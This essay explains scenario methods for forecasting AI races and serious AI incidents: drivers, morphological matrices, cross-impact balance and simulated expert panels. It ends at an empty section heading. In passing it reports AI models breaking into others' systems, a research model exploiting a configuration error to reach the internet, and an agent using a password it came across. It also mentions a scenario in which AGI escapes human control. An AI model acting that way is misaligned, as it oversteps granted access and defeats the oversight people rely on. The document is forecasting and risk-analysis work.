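# Scenario methods for forecasting AI races and serious AI incidents

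## What scenario forecasts are and what they can answer

Scenario methods are ways of studying the future by describing several courses events could take and the causes behind each. American defence analysts developed them after the Second World War, the oil company Shell made them famous in the 1970s, and governments and firms now use them for subjects from climate policy to disaster planning. More recently, researchers have applied them to artificial intelligence, particularly to how a race to build more capable AI or a serious AI incident might unfold.

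An ordinary forecast gives an outcome with a date or a probability. A scenario also describes the events leading to that outcome, so readers can see which assumption the result depends on and dispute it without disputing the rest.

### The vocabulary

"Scenario" has no agreed definition. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) notes that scholars admit to considerable confusion about the word, although nearly everyone in the field uses scenarios. Hughes reviewed the competing typologies and found most agree that a scenario describes a succession of events through time, so an isolated picture of some future year does not qualify. In this sense, a scenario describes a course of events that could happen and its causes, and is usually one of a set. For example, two firms finish models of similar strength in the same month, each shortens its safety tests to release first, and one of the models proves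 easy to misuse for cyberattacks.

A driver is a factor that can take different values and strongly affects the outcome. One example is how far ahead the leading firm is. A firm a year ahead of its rivals can spend two months on extra testing and still be first, while a firm three weeks ahead cannot. A pathway is the sequence of steps that leads from today to a scenario's outcome. For example, a developer hands most of its programming to AI agents without adding staff to check their work. An agent then comes across a password to a customer's network and uses it, and the customer's systems fail.

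"Driver" and "pathway" are common terms in foresight work, though usage varies. Shell's planners wrote of the forces that drive a system, while Convergence Analysis, a research group on AI governance, calls much the same thing "strategic parameters". Shell uses "pathways" in presenting its 2026 energy scenarios. A "pitfall" here is a point on a pathway where a choice or an accident can turn events towards harm, such as a developer's failure to hire more checkers or a stray password. Writers on scenario planning usually use the word for a mistake of method.

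### From RAND to Shell

From 1948 to 1961, Herman Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. He used scenarios there to think about nuclear war, a subject with almost no cases to study. After RAND he helped to found the Hudson Institute, whose 1960s text *The Use of Scenarios* describes the technique as an attempt to set out a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. The analyst follows the sequence to its "branching points dependent upon critical choices" and then explores the branches. Scenarios can thus serve as artificial case histories where real ones are scarce.

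The Hudson text also responds to the criticism that scenarios are unrealistic. It argues that scenarios are not meant to predict, and that critics cannot be sure a scenario departs from reality when nobody yet knows what will happen. This reply is fair but incomplete. The scenario's writer doesn't know what will happen either, and events cannot prove a scenario wrong if it makes no predictions.

Pierre Wack, a former magazine editor who had run planning at Shell's French company, brought the method into business. He and his colleague Edward Newland defined Shell's practice during the 1970s (Harvard Business Review, 2013). Shell's earlier planning system looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) writes that the team's first attempts to replace this system failed. Those attempts combined obvious uncertainties, such as high or low economic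 growth, and managers could not act on the results.

The team then considered the interests of each oil-producing country. It compared each country's reserves with its ability to spend the income, and found none with plenty of both. The countries with the most oil to sell therefore had little reason to pump as much as consumers wanted. The planners inferred that a supply disruption was coming, whatever past output suggested. In September 1972 they presented Shell's top management with six scenarios in two families. One family led to shortage and sharply higher prices. In the other, there was enough oil, and the planners included it largely to show managers how much luck their existing plans required. One scenario in this second family needed what the team called three miracles. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the reserves this scenario required, but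 saw only a very small chance that all of them would. The method's reputation dates from the oil embargo of autumn 1973.

### Exploring, testing and predicting

People build scenarios for three purposes, all of which appear in some form in the Shell case. The first is to explore what could happen and how. An exploratory exercise succeeds if it shows people an important possibility they had ignored and what could cause it.

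Testing a plan means working through it under each scenario to find where it fails. Shell asked its main refining and marketing companies to check their current strategies against two of the shortage scenarios, with one of the benign scenarios for comparison. In 1973 the planners added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption arrived 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. This kind of test requires scenarios that are possible and that differ in ways that affect how well the plan works, but it doesn't require probabilities.

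Predicting means attaching a probability to a defined event by a fixed date, so that anyone can later check the answer. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019), where HLAI means human-level AI, points out that analysts have used scenarios for quantitative forecasting since the 1970s. But a scenario exercise that explores well may be worthless for prediction. Suppose somebody in September 1972 had asked whether a major disruption to oil supply would occur before the end of 1973. Shell's shortage scenarios placed the disruption in 1975, when a price agreement between the oil companies and the producing countries was due for renegotiation. A reader who took that date as a prediction would have wrongly answered "no". The planners' account of the six scenarios also did not give each a numerical probability, so they could not have been scored as forecasts.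 A year later the team considered the disruption certain but still did not know how soon it would come or how high prices would go.

Wack claimed only that scenarios had prepared Shell for the event, "if not the timing". Shell today describes its scenarios as "absolutely not predictions or expectations".

The Shell case calls for some caution even as an example of successful exploration. Wack, who led the work, wrote the fullest account of it, and he estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a historical study of the scenarios, reports that Shell also used them to answer arguments about oil from OPEC, the producers' cartel, and from the Club of Rome, which warned of limits to growth. Wack gives this motive less emphasis. Scenarios can be used to persuade, so it is worth asking who wrote them and for whom.

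*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) observes that probabilities without scenarios are also limited, because a planner given only a 20% chance cannot tell whether any action would change it.

### Why AI questions attract the method

The argument for using scenarios in AI starts from the poor record of other forecasting methods. Convergence Analysis, which works on existential risk (human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future), argues that neither expertise in AI nor skill in forecasting has produced reliable predictions. In a large survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers' answers varied so widely that few could be close to correct, and they changed with the wording of the questions. Skilled forecasters normally begin with a base rate, the frequency of an outcome among similar past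 events, but there are no past transitions to advanced AI to count. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress, held on the forecasting site Metaculus, found that participants only narrowly beat chance. Another analysis, of different AI questions, found a larger margin but also found that such questions are harder than most. The Forecasting Research Institute later had domain experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, debate existential risks for months, but their estimates on AI did not converge.

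Convergence Analysis proposes that strategists examine how a strategy would fare in several plausible futures. In each future, they would judge it against threat models, which describe how a catastrophe could happen, and theories of victory, which describe how the world could avoid one. Few strategies will work in every future. When a strategy succeeds in some scenarios and fails in others, it is worth forecasting the relative likelihood of those scenarios.

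That division of labour is persuasive. The rest of the argument shows that forecasting AI is hard, but that is not evidence that scenario writers do better. Many of them belong to the same expert community whose survey answers looked so unstable.

The method also suits this field because AI changes quickly and because outcomes depend on what rivals choose to do. Anthropic alone released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and two further models on 9 November, according to the chronology in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in November 2026 that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With gaps that small, the effect of a six-week delay depends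 on what the others do in those six weeks. Scenarios can explore each of their possible choices, which extrapolating a trend cannot do.

### The race, the incident and the links between them

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states hurry to build more capable AI because they fear that others will do so first. Firms that compete on price or convenience are not racing in this sense. A serious incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or comes close to causing, major harm outside its developer's control. Between 21 July and 18 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Whether any of these break-ins was a serious incident depends on how much harm counts as major.

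Forecasters need to consider AI races and serious incidents together, because an incident can change the course of a race, for example by slowing it. After a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 and used the time to tighten security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

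An incident can also speed up a race if rivals see a competitor stop and try to overtake it. Delay can shrink a developer's lead. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. The claim that a rival would accelerate in response is an inference from incentives.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) provides the evidence for militarisation, drawn from 43 sessions of a role-playing game about AI competition. Unexpected crises could sharply alter the course of a game, and races often ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Players in charge of firms stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally, so a race can also make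 incidents more likely. Because these are players' choices in a game whose rules presuppose a race, they suggest possible pathways but don't show how common those pathways would be.

### An invented question

To turn a scenario into a prediction, a forecaster needs a question with an answer that outsiders can check. The following one is invented and will serve as a running example:

> Within 12 months, will any leading developer halt training or deployment of its most capable model for at least 30 days for safety reasons?

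The actor is any leading developer, meaning a firm that builds AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. One such firm is enough for a "yes", and listing the firms on the day the question opens prevents later disputes about which ones count. The event is a halt to training or deployment, and the threshold is 30 consecutive days. For the date, the 12 months run from 1 December 2026 to 30 November 2027, and all 30 days must fall within them. A halt "for safety reasons" does not have to follow an incident, and it can be one that a government orders on safety grounds. A halt for lack of money or chips does not count.

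Events just before the opening date show how much these details matter. OpenAI's September pause had the right actor, event and motive, but it would have failed the threshold. It lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Anthropic's case is harder to classify. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that he insisted no security incident had prompted the decision. The delay of at least six weeks exceeds the 30-day threshold, but Anthropic postponed the start of a training run rather than interrupting one. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*,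 from Scripps News, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models while its existing models stayed on sale. Both decisions might count as a "halt" if the word is read loosely, but neither meets a strict definition.

The strict reading is easier to apply. A halt to training means stopping a run already under way on the firm's most capable model in training. A halt to deployment means withdrawing the most capable model that customers can already use. Postponed starts and cancelled launches do not count. This reading makes a "yes" considerably less likely, and a forecaster who skipped the definitions could predict events correctly and still answer the question wrong.

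The question must also specify what counts as evidence. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day pretraining begins, so the company's own documents are the only source for the delay. For the invented question, proof can be a public statement by the developer, a regulatory filing or a published government order. The question therefore covers only acknowledged halts, and a halt that a firm keeps secret counts as a "no".

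### The order of work

To answer such a question, a forecaster first identifies the drivers and combines their values into a small set of scenarios. The forecaster then writes the pathways step by step and marks the pitfalls. *AI 2027* (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents its pathway as dated episodes. Probabilities are assigned next, because a probability of a halt means more once the forecaster can say which steps must happen first. The forecaster then tests the pathways through role-play. In a tabletop exercise, a discussion-based simulation, people play firms and governments and decide how to respond to unfolding events. Their decisions may lead the forecaster to revise a step or a probability. The forecast is graded after the question's closing date. A single yes-or-no answer reveals little about a forecaster's skill, so a fair grade requires many questions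 written with the same care.

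## Choosing the drivers and combining them into scenarios

A set of scenarios can cover only the futures its drivers can describe. If a forecaster working on the invented question leaves governments out of the drivers, none of the scenarios will contain an official order to withdraw a model, however good the later work is. The forecaster therefore searches widely for drivers first and cuts the list afterwards.

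### Finding candidates

Most projects begin with reading and then consult experts. For *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND (2025) started with academic publications on AI and geopolitics. They found little theory in the field, so they added statements from industry, journalists and technologists. They then drafted scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and discussed the drafts with 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers. The interviewees regularly said that whether one actor or many developed AGI would be important to the outcome.

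In these interviews, the RAND team showed people ready-made sketches, with names such as "The New Renaissance" and "The Corked Bottle", and asked which seemed most likely and what might lead to them. People answering such questions mostly improve the interviewer's list and may never mention a factor it lacks. Pavel and colleagues caution that they spoke mainly to AI experts, whose interest in technical matters may have shaped the scenarios.

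In a Delphi panel, experts give their judgements in rounds and revise them after the organisers summarise each round's answers. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommend the technique to AI developers, partly because participants can stay anonymous and need not meet. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or talkative member to sway the rest.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports estimates from 272 experts of how severe the harm from 24 areas of risk would be over five years. The experts estimated each risk twice, once assuming that current practice continues and once assuming that organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Forecasters can compare the two estimates to choose drivers. If the estimates are far apart, the experts think mitigation has a large effect on that risk, and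 a forecaster should include mitigation as a driver. If they are close, other factors matter more.

Despite its size, the panel may suffer from selection bias. Participants judged their own expertise, and in the two recruitment channels where the organisers could track responses, 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. People who worry about AI risk may well have been more willing to take part.

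### Deciding which drivers to keep

A driver is worth including if it has a large effect on the outcome, its value is uncertain, and it overlaps little with the other drivers. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, applied two of these tests when it built a set of AI scenarios for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team began with 25 parameters, each of which could change major decisions about AI policy, investment or research. They cut the list to nine by looking for parameters that were as independent of one another as possible.

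Four of the nine concern the technology:

- AI agents can do common office tasks reliably.
- AI can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold.
- Guardrails are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse.
- Developers have a method for giving AI systems their own goals even when humans can no longer check the systems' work.

The other five concern the competition:

- One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors.
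- The leading US developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- Anyone can download a model whose training used more than 10²⁷ computing operations.
- The US and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to outpace each other.
- At least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed binding limits on AI development.

The team dropped some parameters because they act mainly through others. Public backlash, for example, matters largely because it makes an international agreement more likely. The team also dropped job losses because these depend heavily on how autonomous AI becomes.

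Neither filter tested for uncertainty. This omission matters because a driver becomes a fixed starting point for every scenario once its value is known. For example, the original list included the outcome of the November 2024 US presidential election, which voters decided while the project was still running.

The right list of drivers also depends on the question. One parameter that the Centre for Future Generations dropped was whether a leading company had crossed a danger threshold in its own safety policy that should, in theory, force it to pause. This is a detail in a study of world politics to the early 2030s, but it could be the most important driver for the invented question about a 30-day halt. Drivers of this kind become central when the main actors are firms.

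Precise definitions also let a forecaster determine a driver's current value. If Amodei's November 2026 estimate of the gaps between developers is right, no developer was a clear front-runner at that time by the think tank's thresholds, and the US lead over China was narrow, although the top of his range reaches the one-year threshold. Amodei runs one of the competing firms, so a careful forecaster would look for a second opinion. A third driver, the worst recent incident, had also changed by then because of the break-ins that four developers disclosed over the summer.

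The pace of capability gains is harder to judge, because frequent releases need not mean rapid progress. The Centre for Future Generations measured it with RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks used to compare models with human experts. A score of 1 equals a strong reference solution, and the best model in 2024 scored 0.75. Anyone opening a forecasting question in December 2026 would need a new score, and preferably two taken some months apart, because a single score can't show how fast capabilities are improving.

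### Listing values and counting combinations

General morphological analysis turns a list of drivers into a complete set of combinations. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) describe three steps. The analyst states the problem exactly and breaks it into parameters, then builds a matrix of every combination of their values, and finally removes those that are contradictory, impossible or unlikely. They used the method to write ten scenarios for Earth's next thousand years, to guide astronomers looking for signs of technology on other planets. One of their matrices has two kinds of economy (scarcity or plenty), four kinds of politics (rule by one, few, all or none) and two kinds of society (hierarchical or distributed), which gives 16 combinations.

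Haqq-Misra and colleagues adopt a rule that parameters should be independent of each other and also have many internal connections. Independent here means that choosing a value for one driver does not, by definition, settle the value of another. The drivers may still influence each other in the world, and scenarios would be dull without these connections.

For the invented question, five drivers might look like this:

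| Driver | Possible values from December 2026 to November 2027 |
|---|---|
| Capability pace | slower than in 2026; about the same; faster |
| Leader's lead | under six months; six months or more |
| Worst incident | no serious incident; near miss; major harm |
| Government role | voluntary commitments; binding rules; direct state control |
| Agreement among developers | none; mutual pause |

A near miss is a serious incident that comes close to causing major harm. The drivers' values form 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 combinations.

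The agreement driver is uncomfortably close to the outcome, since a mutual pause might be enough to settle the question. It stays on the list because the definition of a halt is strict. If developers agree only to start no new training runs, they have paused together, but the answer is still "no".

### Striking out combinations

The 108 combinations are too many to write up as scenarios, and some look implausible. In a year with no serious incident, it seems very unlikely that rivals would agree to a mutual pause or that a government would take direct control of AI development, so an analyst might be inclined to exclude both combinations.

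Excluding every combination of "no incident" and "mutual pause" removes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, because pace, lead and government role can still take any value. Excluding "no incident" with "direct state control" removes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, because pace, lead and agreement can still vary. Six combinations contain all three values and are counted in both groups, so the forecaster removes 18 + 12 − 6 = 24 combinations and keeps 84.

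Each exclusion is a judgement about what makes people act, and either could rule out what actually happens. The incident driver covers only the 12 months of the question, so it leaves out the break-ins of summer 2026. If developers agreed in spring 2027 to pause because of those break-ins, and the 12 months passed without a serious incident, the result would be a combination the forecaster has already excluded, a mutual pause with no incident. Anthropic's delay of November 2026 also counts against this exclusion, since Amodei insisted that no security incident had prompted it. A delay by one firm is very different from a pact among rivals, but it shows that developers can be cautious for other reasons.

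Two of RAND's published scenarios would break the rule that state control must follow an incident. In one, by Pavel and colleagues, the US government takes direct control of AI development because the technology turns out to favour attackers over defenders. In the other, from the earlier RAND paper *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a government takeover follows from rapid progress and fear of catastrophe.

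The 2023 paper also sensibly kept a scenario called "Chinese Surprise", in which three Chinese organisations announce a major new advance in AI. The experts whom the team consulted had agreed that China was highly unlikely to produce one, and unlikely to catch up with the United States in producing breakthroughs. Amodei's 2026 estimate still places Chinese models behind, so it doesn't refute those experts. But the gap he describes is small enough that a forecaster would regret having deleted the scenario on their advice.

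It is worth recording the reason for every exclusion and keeping a separate list of the deleted combinations, so that the forecaster can restore them if news undermines the reason for deleting them.

From the 84 survivors the forecaster picks a few that differ sharply. In the following selection, any two scenarios differ on at least three of the five drivers:

| Scenario | Pace | Lead | Worst incident | Government role | Agreement |
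|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race continues | same | under six months | none | voluntary | none |
| Ordered withdrawal | faster | under six months | near miss | binding rules | none |
| Joint stop | same | under six months | major harm | binding rules | mutual pause |
| State takeover | slower | six months or more | major harm | direct control | none |

"Race continues" probably leads to a "no". "Ordered withdrawal" leads to a "yes" if the government keeps the firm's best model off the market for 30 days. In "Joint stop", the answer depends on whether the developers interrupt runs already under way. "State takeover" could lead to either answer, because officials might shut a model down publicly or continue its training in secret. A mutual pause appears in 36 of the 84 surviving combinations, but this count doesn't indicate its probability, because the combinations are not equally likely.

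### A published case with nine drivers

The Centre for Future Generations followed the same procedure on a larger scale. It gave each of the nine parameters two values, present or absent, which makes 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team then looked at pairs and triplets of values and described four groupings that it excluded. Taken literally, those exclusions leave 210 combinations. The team's explanations show how easy it is to make mistakes when excluding combinations.

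One exclusion rules out combining a clear front-runner with a narrow US lead over China when there is no international agreement. The explanation describes a narrow lead as the United States being at least a year ahead, but the team's own definition is less than a year ahead. Under that definition, a narrow US lead is incompatible with an American front-runner but compatible with a Chinese one, because an American developer that trails China is also less than a year ahead of it. The exclusion therefore removes every future in which a Chinese firm leads by a year and there is no international agreement.

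The team also left out futures without large-scale misuse of models that anyone can download, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. However, the pair they list for removal combines powerful open models with inadequate guardrails, which is much closer to the misuse case they wanted to keep. The mistake may be only in the write-up, since the team chose its final scenarios through discussion.

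The team also ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, because it thought AI would probably not become a national security priority without the very rapid gains such research brings. That assumption is doubtful because, as Pavel and colleagues point out, governments may act on what they believe a technology will do, regardless of what it can actually do. If so, two governments could race towards automated research that neither ever achieves.

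After these exclusions, the team grouped the remaining combinations into ten draft narratives and sought comments from 20 experts, none of whom worked directly for the AI industry. The drafts had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but the team revised the set after the experts persuaded it that rival states might instead settle into a long standoff. The team also considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it.

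The resulting report, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each. In "Plateau", progress stalls for lack of good training data. In one ending, cheap, modest tools are widely used, and in the other, criminals exploit open models with broken safeguards. In "Big AI", a few companies control capable agents, and in the darker ending even governments cannot challenge those companies. In "Diplomacy", a major incident slows development, and countries then either license AI cautiously or drift back into competition. "Arms Race" ends in war or in the standoff that the experts proposed. In "Take-off", AI systems accelerate AI research until they reach superintelligence. After strong open models appeared in China, the team revised one of this scenario's endings to spread development over more countries.

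### The two-axis grid

Many scenario planners skip the large matrix. They choose the two drivers that seem most important, give each two values and write one scenario for each of the four cells. People can remember four scenarios, and a group can agree on them in an afternoon.

The Centre for Future Generations used nine drivers in its work, but it presents the scenarios to readers using two variables, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or decentralised. These variables give four combinations for five scenarios, so at least two scenarios must share a combination, and readers can't tell from the summary what distinguishes them.

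For the invented question, a forecaster who used only the leader's lead and the agreement among developers would sort the 84 surviving combinations into four cells. The two cells without an agreement would hold 24 combinations each, and the two with a mutual pause would hold 18 each. "Race continues" and "Ordered withdrawal" would share a cell because both have a short lead and no agreement, yet the first probably gives a "no" and the second may well give a "yes". A single story for that cell would leave out one of the two answers.

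Pavel and colleagues used a larger grid, with two degrees of centralisation and four geopolitical outcomes:

| Who develops AGI | United States gains power | US adversaries gain power | Both lose power | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors in a close race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One leading actor | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

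In the top row, the United States and its allies adopt AGI faster than their rivals and deny them chips, or China reaches rough parity and the two powers compete as in the Cold War. In "The Wild Frontier", cheap AGI spreads to companies, criminals and militants until states can no longer cope. In "The Corked Bottle", an AI incident leads the United States and China to sign a treaty that both evade. In the bottom row, US companies and their government form a close partnership, China uses AGI to strengthen authoritarian rule at home and its influence abroad, or AGI systems escape human control. In the last scenario, China fears falling permanently behind and takes action that could start a war.

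The RAND team chose these scenarios for their impact rather than their probability, and does not claim that the eight cover every future. For example, the team recognized that AGI could strengthen both the United States and its adversaries at the expense of everyone else, but merged this outcome into the first two columns.

A deeper problem with the grid is that its columns are outcomes. In morphological analysis, the analyst combines drivers and then works out what would follow. Here the team paired every degree of centralisation with every outcome in advance, so the table can't show that centralisation affects who gains power. Pavel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that centralisation is perhaps the most crucial factor. Their support for this comes from the interviews and the assumptions they discuss under each scenario. They also acknowledge that the two axes are not fully independent,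 since political decisions shape how many actors can develop AGI.

Reducing a driver to two values can also obscure what happens in a scenario. "The AGI Coup" is in the row for one leading actor, but it begins with several companies racing each other and deploying their systems too hastily. A reader who saw only the grid would miss that detail, which is crucial for a study of AI races.

### Cross-impact balance

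Striking out pairs ignores the effect of other drivers. Two values may fit together well until a third is present, and a pair that looks odd may make sense when other drivers support it. Cross-impact balance, which W. Weimer-Jehle set out in a 2006 paper, deals with this by adding up all the influences on each driver.

The analyst gives each driver a few possible states. Experts then score how each state of one driver affects each state of another, commonly from −3 to +3. A positive score means that the first state promotes the second, and a negative score means that the first hinders the second. The table of these scores is the cross-impact matrix.

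To test a scenario, the analyst takes the state it assigns to each driver and calculates, for every possible state *l* of a driver *j*:

> sum(*j*, *l*) = total of the scores that the chosen states of all other drivers give to *l*

A scenario is consistent if, for every driver, the chosen state has the highest sum among that driver's possible states. Ties are allowed.

A small example uses three drivers from the invented question with two states each. The scores are invented too:

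| Influence of … on … | Pace: faster | Pace: slower | Government: voluntary | Government: binding | Agreement: none | Agreement: pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace: faster | | | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Pace: slower | | | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Government: voluntary | +1 | −1 | | | +2 | −2 |
| Government: binding | −1 | +1 | | | −2 | +2 |
| Agreement: none | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 | | |
| Agreement: pause | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 | | |

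The scores express a simple theory. Faster progress makes firms afraid to stop but also alarms governments a little. Binding rules help firms trust that their rivals will stop too. Firms that have agreed to pause want governments to bind everyone else, while firms without an agreement lobby against rules.

The scenario with faster progress, voluntary commitments and no agreement is consistent because each of its states has the highest sum for its driver. "Faster" receives +1 from voluntary commitments and +2 from the lack of agreement, for a sum of +3, against −3 for "slower". "Voluntary" receives −1 from faster progress and +2 from the lack of agreement, for a sum of +1, against −1 for "binding". "No agreement" receives +1 and +2 from the other two states, for a sum of +3, against −3 for "pause".

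The same calculation for all eight combinations gives the following sums for the chosen states. The scores in this example mirror each other, so the alternative state's sum always has the same size and the opposite sign. A negative sum therefore means that the alternative would fit better.

| Pace, government, agreement | Pace | Government | Agreement | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster, voluntary, none | +3 | +1 | +3 | yes |
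| Faster, voluntary, pause | −1 | −3 | −3 | no |
| Faster, binding, none | +1 | −1 | −1 | no |
| Faster, binding, pause | −3 | +3 | +1 | no |
| Slower, voluntary, none | −3 | +3 | +1 | no |
| Slower, voluntary, pause | +1 | −1 | −1 | no |
| Slower, binding, none | −1 | −3 | −3 | no |
| Slower, binding, pause | +3 | +1 | +3 | yes |

Two scenarios remain, an unregulated race and a regulated pause. A two-axis grid of government role and agreement would have required four scenarios, including a pause under purely voluntary commitments, even though such a pause would be unstable by these scores.

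The analyst can also see where an inconsistent combination would lead by repeatedly switching every driver at once to its best-fitting state. Faster progress with binding rules and a pause turns into the regulated pause after one step. Slower progress with voluntary commitments and no agreement turns into the race. The other four inconsistent combinations end up alternating endlessly between "faster, voluntary, pause" and "slower, binding, none". This alternation is not a forecast, because real firms and governments don't all change course at the same moment.

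A single opinion can change the result. Suppose one expert argues that faster progress would alarm governments far more, and the scores for its effect on government become −3 for "voluntary" and +3 for "binding". In the race scenario, "voluntary" now totals −3 + 2 = −1 and "binding" totals +1, so the race is no longer consistent. No other scenario with faster progress is consistent either, which leaves only the regulated pause. A forecaster who accepted this would become much more confident of a "yes" because one judgement moved by two points.

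The example deliberately leaves out incidents. A serious incident may bring strict rules, which make further incidents less likely. In the matrix, the rules would therefore count against the incident that caused them, and the method might reject an ordinary sequence of events. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) acknowledges that cross-impact balance looks for stable states and does not explicitly model sudden breaks between one order and another. It adds that a consistent scenario can still make an unconvincing story. For AI races, where a break may be the main event, the method works better as a check on scenarios than as the only way to produce them.

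Koessler and Schuett describe another form of cross-impact analysis, in which analysts break an issue into contributing events and ask experts how likely these are. This can identify likely as well as possible futures. They report that Kilian and colleagues applied the technique to AI in 2023, establishing correlations between factors in the global social and technical landscape of AI and generating scenarios from them. Such work can show which factors tend to occur together, but it is less useful for predicting what an intervention would change. A correlation between short leads and weak safety agreements, for example, does not show which causes the other.

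### Panels simulated by a language model

Filling in the matrix takes a lot of expert time. The small example needed 24 scores, and the full five-driver version of the invented question would need 134. Ross and Ross built a system for German energy policy with 15 drivers of three states each, which gives more than 14 million possible combinations, and they used a language model to produce the 1,890 scores it needed.

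One model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, played five experts in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. The simulated experts had instructions to argue, avoid agreeing too quickly and record dissent before reaching a consensus. These experts chose the drivers, defined the states and agreed on every score, each with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The model later played ten representatives of interest groups, who selected one course of events from those the analysis had produced, and three specialists, who turned that course of events into numbers for energy models. Ross and Ross say the procedure can produce a new set of scenarios in days, compared with months for conventional work. They kept the transcripts, which are more than 250,000 words long, so that anyone can check how the simulated panel reached a score.

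To address the sensitivity problem, they also ran the calculation 10,000 times, varying the scores at random around the panel's estimates, with larger variations where the panel had less confidence. At the lowest confidence rating, the standard deviation was 1.5 points, so a shift like the one that eliminated the race above would not be unusual. A scenario that stays consistent in most runs does not depend on any single score being exactly right.

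The paper is a proof of concept that has not been peer reviewed, and it reports no comparison of the panel's answers with human experts' answers to the same questions or with later events. The random variations cover small errors around the model's estimates, but if the model is wrong about how two drivers interact, all 10,000 runs will be centred on the same mistake. The five characters are played by one model, so they may also share its blind spots, even when they disagree. Ross and Ross mention that a different AI model could play each expert, which might help to the extent that those models make different mistakes.

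The instructions also influenced the outcome. The simulated interest groups were told to prefer courses of events that reach net-zero emissions by 2050 unless they could justify an exception, and they chose one that does. A forecaster could use such a panel to draft a first matrix for an AI race, then ask human experts to dispute the scores that determine which scenarios are kept. To test the simulated scores, researchers would need to have people fill in the same matrix without seeing the model's answers, or build a matrix from information available at a past date and compare its scenarios with what followed.

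## Writing the pathways and finding the pitfalls

A combination of driver values specifies a scenario's conditions but not the events that lead to them. "Ordered withdrawal", one of the four scenarios selected for the invented question, combines faster progress, a lead of under six months, a near miss, binding rules and no agreement among developers. The forecaster still has to work out who does what and when, and whether it can all happen before 30 November 2027.

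### Working forwards

The writer starts with the world as it is and works forward in short periods, such as three months. In each period, the writer chooses each actor's next move based on what the actor knows and wants at that point, then checks whether it has the money, staff, chips and legal powers to make the move, and how long the move would take. The result is the starting point for the next period, and the process repeats until the closing date.

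An actor's knowledge limits what it does as much as its goals do. A regulator, for example, cannot respond to a break-in that a firm has kept secret.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* gives a good example of a single move. In mid-2026 in the scenario, Chinese intelligence officers want to steal the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the best model at OpenBrain, a fictional American firm. They think they can do it only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They can steal the current model now, or wait for a better one and risk being unable to steal it. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2.

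The scenario then tests whether such a theft is physically possible. It assumes a file of about 3 terabytes, with the thieves copying roughly 4% of it from each of 25 servers. At just under a gigabyte per second, each share of about 100 gigabytes could leave the building in a couple of minutes without causing a major spike in traffic. The calculation removes file size as a reason to think the theft is impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone will steal a model.

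AI 2027 also tracks how much AI speeds up AI research. With a "progress multiplier" of 1.5, OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 10 in June 2027 and 50 that September. About half of ordinary AI progress comes from better algorithms, and the other half comes from more computing power, which continues to grow at its usual pace. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast as normal, which AI 2027 rounds to "about 5x". Tracking progress this way makes it harder for scenario writers to give a firm abilities it hasn't had time to develop.

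### Working backwards

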